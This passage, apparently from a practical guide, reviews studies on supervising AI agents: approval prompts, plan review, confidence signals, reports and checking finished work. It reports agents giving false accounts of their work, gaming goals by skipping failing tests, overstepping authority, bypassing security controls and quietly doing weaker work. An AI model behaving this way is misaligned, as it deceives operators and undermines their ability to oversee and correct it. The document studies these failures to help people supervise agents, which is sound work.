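| Catch rate | Expected loss prevented per prompt | After paying 50 cents for the question |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4.00 | $3.50 gain |
| 13.6%, the average in Anthropic's experiment | $0.54 | $0.04 gain |
| 5%, after 50 or more prompts | $0.20 | $0.30 loss |

The operator breaks even at a catch rate of 12.5%. Nobody has measured these catch rates for emails, so the last two rows only illustrate how quickly inattention can cancel the benefit of a prompt.

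A question also costs less when the operator stops reading. The 50 cents pays for a minute of the operator's time, but clicking "approve" after three seconds costs only about 2.5 cents. If the operator still catches 5% of the bad emails, that prevents 20 cents of expected loss, so careless approval is slightly better than none. It gains about 18 cents per prompt, while spending the full minute and catching 90% of the bad emails gains $3.10.

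Prompts about harmless actions make the useful prompts less effective. Suppose the agent takes 100 actions a day, of which five are client emails with a total expected loss of $20 and the rest can do no real damage. If the operator is asked to approve all 100 actions and their catch rate drops to 5%, they prevent $1 of that loss. If they are asked to approve only the emails and their catch rate stays at 17%, they prevent $3.40 with a twentieth of the prompts.

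### What a prompt should show

Operators can also catch more unsafe requests by using approval prompts that show more of the relevant information. In an experiment from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

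Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

- With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests.
- With the exact details of the action, they approved 43.3%.
- When the prompt also showed the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 32.5%.
- When it organised the same facts around the consequence, for example by stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, they approved 24.2%.

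Only 20 people saw each version, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts at all. The fullest prompt also increased the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33 and reduced the share of legitimate requests people approved from 91.7% to 85.8%.

These costs look small for a client email. At $30 an hour, the extra 17 seconds cost 14 cents. If the catch rates carried over to client emails, the fullest prompt would reduce the expected loss by $1.23 more than the short description would. It would be the better choice unless wrongly holding back a good email cost more than about $19, and an operator can usually send a good email later. But the catch rates probably wouldn't fully carry over, because people look harder when half of the requests are unsafe. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become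 the main risk when violations are rare.

For a mailbox agent, a good preview would show the email's full text, all its recipients, any attachments and where their contents came from. It would also quote the operator's restrictions, such as "don't mention the price before Thursday". The software should produce the preview from the action itself, because an agent that has misunderstood the job may also describe the action wrongly.

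### Approving a plan

Reviewing a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, before the agent has done anything. But a plan only describes future work, and a bad one can be convincing. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people were given six everyday tasks to complete with an agent that first wrote a plan and then turned each step into an action. Participants were split into four groups by whether they could edit the plan, and whether they could approve or change each action or had to let the agent carry out the plan automatically.

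The agent's original plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. The table shows how many of the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans said they trusted each one. It also shows how often the result was correct with no human involvement and with human involvement at both stages.

| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no involvement | Correct result, involved in plan and actions |
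|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 96% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 85% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, 87% of people trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the correct ones, so their trust had essentially no resolution. He et al. suggest that people found the plans plausible because all of them had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

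Letting people edit the plans didn't improve their calibration, and it had mixed effects on the results. In the currency task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so it carried out only one of them. A few people split the step and got the right result. But others damaged plans that had been correct, and performance on the alarm task fell significantly. Across all six tasks, people who were involved at both stages got 56% right and the agent by itself got 54%, which was not a significant difference. Being involved also took more mental effort.

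A good plan didn't guarantee a good result. In the Japan task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing the plan couldn't have prevented that, but approving the actions significantly improved the results. In the credit card task, the plan was imperfect but usually worked. He et al. count trust in that plan as miscalibrated, which seems harsh because they had asked people whether the plan could lead to a correct outcome.

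The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much older and weaker than today's models, and acted in a simulation. A current agent could probably handle two transactions in one step, so the success rates are out of date. People's reactions to a well-written plan have probably changed less, and today's agents write more convincingly.

This result is hard to reconcile with the 39% of plans that Claude Code users reject, unless the two groups were judging different things. The participants in He's study were doing tasks set by the researchers, so they could object only to mistakes. Claude Code users have their own goals and may reject a sound plan because they want something else. If so, reviewing a plan works well for finding out that the agent has misunderstood what you want, but less well for finding out whether the plan will work.

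Before reading a plan, an operator can list what the result must include, what the agent mustn't touch and which steps are irreversible, then check the plan for each item. This makes the review depend less on how plausible the plan sounds. In the Japan task, the list would have included the hotel price limit and the date of the deer park visit, and the operator could have used it again to check the itinerary.

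For long tasks, it also helps to check the agent's work partway through. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, sometimes checking only at the end and sometimes at intermediate points chosen by a model of the expected time. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them.

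As a simplified example, suppose a task has 30 one-minute steps, each with a 2% chance of going wrong, and a mistake spoils everything after it. If the operator checks only at the end, the agent wastes 7.7 minutes of work on average. If the operator also checks after steps 10 and 20 and corrects any mistake they find, the average falls to 3.1 minutes. The two extra checks save time if each takes less than about 2.3 minutes. This assumes the agent can redo the work, so any step it can't undo needs its own approval point, wherever it falls in the task.

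### Where to put the approval points

Many operators of coding agents now have to add prompts instead of removing them. By 12 November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Someone deciding which approvals to add, for a mailbox or for code, could proceed in this order:

1. **Block what the agent never needs to do.** "Ask" can look like a cautious setting, but it only postpones the decision. In Yan's experiment, 35 people wrote their own rules and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. They later approved two thirds of the unauthorised actions that these rules sent back to them, and blocked fewer such actions overall than people who had to approve everything. They felt just as much in control. If a mailbox agent never needs to create forwarding rules, the operator should remove that permission.

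2. **Leave routine actions to automatic checks.** This covers actions that the operator can easily undo or that can do little harm, such as searching and labelling messages. If the product has no automatic check, the agent can still do these alone. Auto mode's results come mainly from coding, so an operator shouldn't count on a similar check to spot an email that is merely unwise.

3. **Keep prompts for the few costly actions, and insist on a preview.** With ten client emails a week, the operator can afford a minute for each. It is better to approve them in small batches than after an afternoon of other prompts. If the operator notices that they have stopped reading, they should first look for prompts to remove.

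4. **Review the plan before a long task.** For a job such as chasing a year of unpaid invoices, the plan should name the clients, the sources of the amounts and the points at which the agent will stop. One of those points should come before the first reminder goes out, because a mistake in the amounts would affect every client.

5. **Ask again when the plan changes.** *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, recommends keeping boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. If the operator approved reminders to 12 clients and the agent finds a thirteenth, it should ask before writing to that client. The same applies if the text, recipient or attachment changes after the operator has seen the preview.

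## Reading the agent's reports and giving it feedback

Operators learn much of what they know about an agent's work from its questions, statements of confidence, progress notes and final summary. For example, an operator who approves reminders to 12 clients and then goes to lunch will probably learn what happened from a message the agent wrote. Operators also send the agent corrections, but many of these affect only the current conversation.

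### When the agent asks a question

In Anthropic's records of Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, its questions also increased faster than users' interruptions did. Hard tasks usually leave more undecided, so an agent that asks when it is uncertain would ask more often on them. Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty", but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

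The rate alone can't show whether the agent asks at the right times. One agent might ask about the decisions that matter, while another asks just as many questions about file names and guesses at the rest. Complex tasks also contain more decisions, so an agent with a fixed chance of asking at each one would ask more on complex tasks without being any better at recognising what it doesn't know. An operator can test the timing by leaving out a detail the agent needs. If there are two Sams in the address book, the agent should ask which one when told to "send Sam the contract", but not when told to "send Sam Okafor the contract".

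Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), compared with 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to ask for approval. When the agent offers a choice, it can influence which option the user picks. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked through a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favour. With two options and no influence, the figure would be about 50%.

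Following the agent's recommendation may do no harm when both options are reasonable. But an operator who wants to make the decision themselves should choose before reading the recommendation, or ask the agent for the options and their drawbacks without recommending one.

### What stated confidence is worth

An agent's stated confidence is useful if it separates the good work from the bad. Suppose the mailbox agent is wrong about 38 of every 100 messages it chooses to delete, and it marks half of its choices "sure" and half "unsure". If it is right about 90% of the first group and 34% of the second, an operator who checks only the 50 unsure choices will find 33 of the 38 mistakes. If the labels are unrelated to accuracy, checking 50 will find about 19. The agent doesn't need to state an accurate percentage for this to work, as long as it marks the choices most likely to be wrong as "unsure".

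Showing people a confidence score doesn't necessarily change their trust. *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 74 people checked the labels an AI system gave to 160 pictures. Half the labels were wrong, and the researchers had cropped and blurred half the pictures. Everyone used four versions of the screen, one without confidence information and three that showed it as a colour, a percentage or a bar graph. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 44.7 without the information and between 45.3 and 47.5 with it, which was not a significant difference. Yet 93% of people preferred one of the versions that showed confidence.

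The system was wrong half the time, so higher average trust would have been a poor goal. A good display should raise trust in correct labels and lower it in wrong ones, but Ingram and colleagues found no sign of that either. People mostly judged by what they could see. On clear pictures, their trust averaged 72 after a correct label and 24 after a wrong one. The displays had a better chance to help on blurred pictures, but they made no detectable difference there.

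The scores themselves may have been the problem. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, point out that an image classifier often gives its label a high probability even when the label is wrong. They compared a classifier that used this probability as its confidence with one that used a second network, trained to predict whether the label was correct. Both were right 80% of the time and requested help when confidence was low. In the first round, people let through an average of 4.75 of the 10 wrong labels without the second network and 2.37 with it. With the second network, they also stepped in unnecessarily less than half as often, and their trust was about 34% higher.

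Only 16 people took part over two rounds, all engineers and scientists at the laboratory that ran the study, which has applied for a patent on the method. They saw the request for help before deciding whether to step in, but saw the confidence score only afterwards. The improvement in their decisions is therefore better evidence for asking for help at the right time than for displaying a confidence score.

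Agents built on language models usually express confidence in words, which can affect people whether or not the confidence is justified. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes earlier findings that a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but..." changes both trust and reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI system's certainty was high. Citations can also increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer, according to evidence cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that agents' confidence is still often poorly calibrated and may mislead users.

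General warnings don't solve this, because they apply equally to good and bad answers. In an experiment on health information, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that warnings about risk lowered people's trust in language models but didn't change how confident people were that they knew when to rely on one.

An operator can ask the agent what it based each choice on, rather than how sure it is. For example, the operator can ask for a list of the messages it marked for deletion without opening them, check those messages first, and compare the list with the log.

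### What users say goes wrong

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studies "delegation failures", in which an agent departs from the user's expectations of how it should carry out a task. Falsely reporting that a coding problem is solved counts as a delegation failure, but failing to solve it doesn't. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They listed the types of failure in 120 posts, then used an AI model to search for types they had missed, which added six and brought the final list to 23 types in seven groups. A classifier found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts.

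| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | Runs on long after it has stopped making progress |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Takes a serious step without asking |
| Poor social behaviour | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should |
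| Exposing information | 2.5% | Reveals customers' names |
| Gaming the goal | 1.9% | Skips failing tests instead of fixing the code |

More than half of the misrepresentations were false accounts of the agent's own actions. One user found that the agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, though it had reported changing it. The rest were about the state of the computer, the agent's tools or the sources it cited.

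These percentages are shares of what people chose to post, mostly about coding, so 17.3% is not the chance that a given report is false. People post about failures that annoy them and can't post about ones they never notice. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures in a sample the researchers checked by hand.

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users about these failures in July and August 2026. When first asked for an example from memory, only 36 people described a specific delegation failure, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Each person then read short scenarios for five kinds, and every kind had happened to at least one participant. Excessive flattery or apology had happened to 13 of the 16 people asked about it, although nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many participants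 had experienced it.

People also rated how severe each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, the more severe ones were harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61. Bypassing a security control and taking a serious step without permission were both rated severe and hard to notice. Part of the correlation may exist because a failure seems worse when it is hidden. The scenarios were also imagined, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. Still, an operator who has noticed only minor problems for a month has only weak evidence that there were no major ones.

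Participants who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less severe, on a five-point scale, than those who only found it plausible. They also thought it was easier to notice and were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned that the failure was manageable. But people can only report failures they noticed, so the survey tends to miss the best-hidden ones. It also recruited frequent users, so people who had stopped using agents after a bad failure were unlikely to take part.

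The study gives some reason to prefer an agent that asks slightly too often. Reddit users complained over three times as often about agents that failed to ask when they should have as about agents that asked unnecessarily. Survey participants rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 out of 5. The operator's attention still limits how many questions are useful.

### Progress notes and final summaries

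The most commonly reported single failure, at 15.4%, was an agent that kept running without getting anywhere. A note such as "47 of 300 invoices matched" makes this easier to spot than "still working on the invoices", which the agent could write all night. If the next note, 20 minutes later, still has 47, the operator can stop the job. The safest thing to count is something that other software records, such as rows in a spreadsheet. One Reddit user described an agent that improved its figures for resolving support tickets by closing them before customers had confirmed the fix.

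Final summaries raise a different problem, because they describe results that the operator may never look at. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 22.6% of those episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. That share grew over time, but the overall rate of episodes fell, so false reports may not have become more common. As on Reddit, the figure includes only failures that people caught.

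Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with the software's logs across 5,851 coding sessions and 355,942 actions. On average, a final message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. From that message alone, an AI model could reconstruct only about a fifth of the log.

Low coverage is less worrying than it sounds, partly because of how the researchers counted it. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical summary made four claims, each of which the researchers matched to at most one action. Even a completely honest summary of that length could cover no more than 7% of the actions. "I read all 40 configuration files" would count as mentioning one action. Which actions a summary leaves out matters more than how many, since an operator needs to hear about any deletion but can do without an account of 50 routine file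 reads. Only 0.3% of the logged actions looked irreversible, so a summary could list all of those and still be short.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether summaries drift towards the agent's original plan. For 2,327 sessions, they sorted the steps in the plan, the actions and the summary into six broad types and compared the resulting sequences. The further the agent had departed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan rather than its actions.

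Part of this pattern comes from how the match is measured. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the summary can't match the plan better than it matches the log. When the log differs from the plan, the summary could match either one better, and in the sessions that departed furthest from the plan, it typically matched the plan better. The comparison covers only the order and type of actions, so it doesn't show that the summaries were false. It is still a good reason to ask the agent at the end of a long job, "What did you do differently from the plan?"

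Some claims had no support in the logs. One agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files, and another said it had uploaded its changes when it hadn't. The researchers tried using an AI model to judge such claims, but it accepted 37 of the 63 that a human reader had judged unsupported, so they drew no conclusions from its overall results. If an operator asks a second AI system to check a summary, it may be just as lenient, although a stronger model might do better than the small one the researchers used.

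OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done weaker work on some tasks without disclosing it, so even an accurate list of actions doesn't establish that the work was good.

An operator can make summaries easier to check by asking the agent to follow each result with the action that confirmed it. For a job chasing unpaid invoices, the claims and the supporting records might look like this:

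| Claim in the summary | What the records should contain |
|---|---|
| "I sent all 12 reminders." | 12 sent messages, addressed to the 12 clients in the plan |
| "Nobody has paid since Friday." | A check of the bank records, made just before the reminders went out |
| "I found no earlier complaints." | The searches, including the words used and the folders covered |
| "Everything is up to date." | Nothing specific, so ask what "everything" covers |

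Finding errors in a long log is hard work, but a specific claim at least tells the operator what to look for.

### Which corrections last

Corrections don't always solve the problem. In the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, only 9.3% of episodes ended in a visible resolution, and 91.5% of those resolutions required the user to correct the agent explicitly. The 91.5% figure is high partly because the study counted only episodes in which the user had objected. In some episodes without a visible resolution, developers may have fixed the problem themselves outside the conversation. But the same kinds of trouble tended to persist into the next session on the same project.

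Perhaps some of those corrections didn't carry over between sessions. Each Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window, the text that the model can take into account. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code then loads two kinds of text: instructions that the user writes in a file called CLAUDE.md, and notes that Claude writes for itself based on the user's corrections and preferences. Anthropic also says that Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md file after compaction, so an instruction there is less likely to be lost than one typed into a long conversation. Summer Yue used a different agent, but her instruction is the kind that belongs in such a file.

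| Feedback | Does a later session retain it? | Can the agent still act against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction in conversation | Only if someone, or the agent, saves it | Yes |
| Standing instruction in a file | Yes, if the product loads the file | Yes |
| Example of good work | Only if the operator stores it with the instructions | Yes |
| Removed permission | Yes, until somebody changes the setting | No, unless another permission has the same effect |

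Any notes the agent saves are worth reading, because it may record an operator's instruction "don't email Marta about this" as a rule never to email Marta.

Examples are most useful where an instruction could mean several things. Tang and colleagues found that agents misread the developer's intent in 27% of episodes, and in 44% of those the developer had left out something important. One developer wanted a long list split into numbered pages, but the agent made it scroll endlessly, which a sketch would have prevented. But an agent may copy the wrong feature of an example, such as an old price in a model email, so the operator should point out what makes the example good.

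Telling an agent not to do something is weaker than removing its permission to do it, because the agent has to find, understand and follow the instruction each time. Anthropic's documentation describes both the instruction file and the saved notes as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action regardless of what Claude decides, it recommends a hook, a small program that runs before the action. In Tang's data, agents broke an explicit instruction or limit in 38% of episodes. The researchers attributed nearly three quarters of those cases to a failure to follow instructions.

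Even a low failure rate adds up. If an agent writes 500 client emails a year and obeys "never send these without asking" 99% of the time, it will send about five without asking. Removing its permission to send prevents this. But permissions can't make an email polite or stop a draft from promising an unrealistic delivery date, so those corrections have to be instructions.

In the delegation-failure survey, new or changed instructions were the most common longer-term remedy among users who had experienced a failure, at 36% of the total. These users tended to change permissions after an agent overstepped its authority, and to check its work manually after misrepresentation. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing permissions.

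Mittal and colleagues describe the experienced users as more pragmatic, which seems fair for everyday annoyances. But the people who had only imagined the failures may have had the better idea for rare, serious ones. Someone who has dealt with several small oversteps by rewording an instruction has no evidence that rewording will prevent a large one. After an agent changed more than it should have, one participant discarded the work, redid the targeted fix by hand, wrote explicit limits on scope, and began reviewing the actual changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

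### Turning a complaint into a rule

Suppose the agent quotes a client last year's price in a draft. The operator notices and types, "Be more careful with prices." The agent will probably apologise, but neither of them can tell afterwards whether it has complied. Anthropic advises writing instructions that are "concrete enough to verify", such as "Use 2-space indentation" for code. The operator could put this in the standing instructions instead:

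> When a draft to a client states a price, copy the price from that client's newest file in the Quotes folder and put the file's name above the draft. If there is no file, write PRICE MISSING and ask me.

To test the rule, the operator should turn off sending and start a new session, which also tests whether the rule carries over. They could then give the agent six messages:

- Three ask for a price and have one matching quote each.
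- One comes from a client with both an old quote and a new one.
- One comes from a client with no quote.
- One asks only about opening hours.

The agent passes if it uses the right price and file name in the first four drafts, writes PRICE MISSING in the fifth and asks about it, and answers the sixth message normally. The sixth message tests whether the agent applies the rule to everything.

A pass shows that the agent can follow the rule, but it is weak evidence that the agent will do so reliably. An agent that breaks the rule in 20% of relevant emails would still get five out of five right about a third of the time. The operator should keep approving client emails and compare each price with the named file. If wrong prices keep appearing, rewriting the rule a third time probably won't help much. The operator would do better to have the agent leave the price blank and let other software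 fill it in from the quote.

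## Checking finished work and staying able to do so

Delegating a job to an agent saves time only if checking the work is faster than doing it, and for many jobs it is. An operator can compare the price in a draft with the price in the client's quote without redoing the draft. Matching 300 payments to 300 invoices by hand might take a day, but adding up the matched invoices and comparing the total with the bank statement takes a minute.

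Comparing the totals tests the outcome using the finished work and a record that the agent didn't write, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did. Similarly, after an agent deletes old newsletters from a mailbox, the operator could search the trash for the names of current clients and look at any messages that turn up.

If no such test exists, the operator can inspect the changes directly. Programmers use a "diff", which shows the lines an edit added or removed. In a mailbox, the sent folder and the trash show which messages the agent sent or deleted. The agent's summary is a poor substitute because it may leave things out, and even a detailed log can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items added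 to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

### How much a random sample finds

A correct total can hide mistakes. If the agent credits one client's payment to another, the sum doesn't change. The operator therefore also needs to check some individual items, and can work out in advance how likely that check is to reveal a problem.

Suppose a share *f* of the items is faulty, and a check recognises a faulty item with probability *d*. One random check then finds a fault with probability *f* × *d*, and finds nothing with probability 1 − *f* × *d*. The chance that *k* independent checks all find nothing is (1 − *f* × *d*)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one fault is

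1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ᵏ

If 5% of the items are faulty, the results are:

| Random checks | Operator recognises every fault (*d* = 1) | Operator recognises half (*d* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 59 | 95% | 78% |
| 119 | 99.8% | 95% |

An operator who checks 20 items and recognises only half of the faults will probably find nothing wrong, even though one item in 20 is faulty. Halving *d* roughly doubles the number of checks needed for the same chance of success. (The formula assumes a large job. With only 100 items, 20 perfect checks would find a fault 68% of the time instead of 64%.)

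A few checks are usually enough to reveal a frequent fault. If 38% of the messages the agent selects for deletion should be kept, correctly checking five of them gives you a 91% chance of finding at least one mistake.

The sample has to be random. The 20 messages at the top of a folder may all come from the same hour of the agent's work, and an agent that lost an instruction halfway through a job would pass a check of its first 20 items. A spreadsheet can number the items and pick some at random, but the agent shouldn't choose them.

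When a sample reveals a fault, the operator should work out what went wrong and check every item where it could have happened again. Correcting only the item found can leave many other faults in place. In a job with 300 items and 15 faults, checking a random sample of 20 items without missing anything finds one fault on average and leaves 14.

Sampling is a bad way to find rare but serious mistakes. If one item in 1,000 is faulty, 20 checks have only a 2% chance of finding a fault. The operator should therefore check every high-stakes item and sample the rest. Suppose ten of the 300 invoices are for $5,000 and the others are for $50, and a mistake loses the whole amount. If 5% of each kind are faulty, the expected loss is $2,500 on the large invoices and $725 on the small ones. Checking the ten large invoices covers 78% of the expected loss with 3% of the checks.

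### What people miss in an action log

Operators rarely know their own *d*. Three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give some idea of it, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent operates a web browser and logs its plan, actions and screenshots of the pages it visits.

In the opening study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and reviewed the results. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the people affected noticed. Others ignored a warning sign, including one participant who noticed that the agent wasn't on the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

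Participants found the log long and repetitive, so the researchers tried shorter presentations. They made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people to use them to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. The checklist also took the longest to review. Each kind of summary came with different questions, which may explain some of these differences.

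People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible series of steps can still go wrong at one of them, and the mistake is harder to see in a flowchart than the steps are.

The final study compared the original log with a new display that linked the checklist to the relevant parts of the log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes per answer.

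| | Original log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster but not find more of them, and when people missed an error, they were more confident in their judgment. The study had few participants, so the effects on speed and confidence are uncertain.

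The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. Its ticks were based on the agent's own log, so a requirement wrongly logged as complete still got a green tick. An operator can avoid this by checking the result against their own list of requirements, such as the one they used to review the plan. The list of assumptions is still worth requesting, because participants liked it and it can reveal questions nobody thought to raise, such as whether the family qualified for the Washington resident discount.

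People caught 54% of the wrong answers in the final study, so the 40% in the sampling table may be more realistic than the 64%. But the study used tricky questions about websites, and recognising a client's message in the trash should be easier.

### When reviewers approve more and comment less

*d* can also change as a reviewer gains experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Habituation at the Gate*, using reviews of code written by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop software. A programmer or an agent proposes a change in a "pull request", and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. They analysed 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes.

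Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

The typical delay before a review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The delay includes time the change spent in a queue, so the increase doesn't mean that people read more carefully. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation under a growing workload.

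Better agents could also explain it, since their makers updated them during those months. The study has several pieces of evidence on this point, but none of them settles it:

- **Human code.** Approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers hadn't become more lenient towards everyone, but a rise for agents alone is also what one would expect if agents were improving.
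- **Size.** The typical change didn't get smaller. It could still have got better.
- **Experience and date.** Approval followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the date, which counts against a general improvement in agents. But both numbers rise together for every reviewer, and some people had only ten reviews, so it is hard to separate them.
- **Comments.** Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust good code would have kept inspecting it as closely. But the study counted comments, and a reviewer who finds fewer problems has less to comment on.

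A September 2026 follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang), weakens the case for habituation a little. It used the same reviews and confirmed the rise in approvals, but described it as small. The average reviewer's approval rate went from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second. Reviewers commented less often, but there was no clear sign that they put less into each comment. Their comments were about as long, technical and varied as before, and about as likely to ask for something specific. Yu, Liu and Zhang acknowledge that agents may have improved, and say the best test would be how often accepted changes later turn out to be defective.

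*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 code changes by agents after reviewers accepted them, and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Little distinguished the changes that would need fixing from the rest at the time they were accepted. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 accepted bug fixes by agents and concluded that acceptance doesn't reliably reflect the quality of the code.

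The agents also differ. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) counted how often developers undid an accepted change within 90 days. The rate for OpenAI's Codex was about half the rate for human code. Devin's rate was about 1.3 times the human rate, and the rates for three other agents were no different from the human rate.

By June 2025, reviewers were approving agents' changes about ten percentage points more often than human ones. That preference may have been justified for Codex, but it is hard to justify for agents in general, given the higher odds of later fixes. The comparison isn't exact, because the quality of accepted code also depends on how strictly reviewers filter it. The results also don't show whether defects became rarer as approvals rose, so agents may have earned some of the extra trust. An operator whose own approvals are rising can check how many approved items later needed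 correcting.

### Finished work that is wrong

Even an attentive reviewer may not know what a fault looks like. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, an October 2026 study by Ma and colleagues, gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists 30 minutes to complete a hiring assignment with a coding agent. They had to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company. As the instructions pointed out, the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a stand-in for that information.

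By default, the agent defined "leaving" using the same measurements it then used to predict who would leave. A model built this way can score 90% accuracy or more and still be useless for predicting who will leave. Of the 15 people who produced a trained model, 11 had this flaw in theirs, and none of the 11 noticed it, although four were experts.

The people who delegated more got further with the assignment but understood less of the result. One designer sent the agent only two prompts and submitted a complete notebook, but couldn't explain how the model worked. The link between delegating more and producing invalid work is less certain. Those who mainly tried to finish the assignment completed 74% of it on average and scored 52% for validity, while those who mainly tried to understand it completed 23% and scored 62%. With so few people, the ten-point gap in validity could easily be due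 to chance.

People who had trusted AI more before the session were more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. An operator's satisfaction with a finished job may therefore reflect the trust they started with. Novices also tended to overestimate their own involvement. Seven of the 12 said they usually stayed more involved than they did in this task, and none said they were usually less involved. The task was unfamiliar to many of them, which may explain part of the gap.

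The accuracy score depended on labels that the agent had invented, so it only appeared to test the outcome. A useful test needs something the agent didn't produce, such as a record of who actually left. Without one, the operator could have compared the measurements used to define "leaving" with those used to predict it. The two participants who asked agents to review the work and finished the whole assignment both missed the flaw.

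Ma and colleagues also had participants review a flawed analysis without AI. More than half caught most of the mistakes that were plain from the text, but almost nobody caught those that required comparing a claim with its evidence. In one passage, the figures showed practically no relationship between two measurements, while the text discussed what a negative relationship would mean. All 20 participants missed the mismatch. When time is short, tracing three important claims back to their evidence is probably better than reading the whole document once.

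### Why supervision can erode skill

Experts were more likely than novices to understand what the agent had built, but expertise takes practice, and delegating work reduces that practice. Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses automated industrial plants where people had to watch for trouble and take over when it came.

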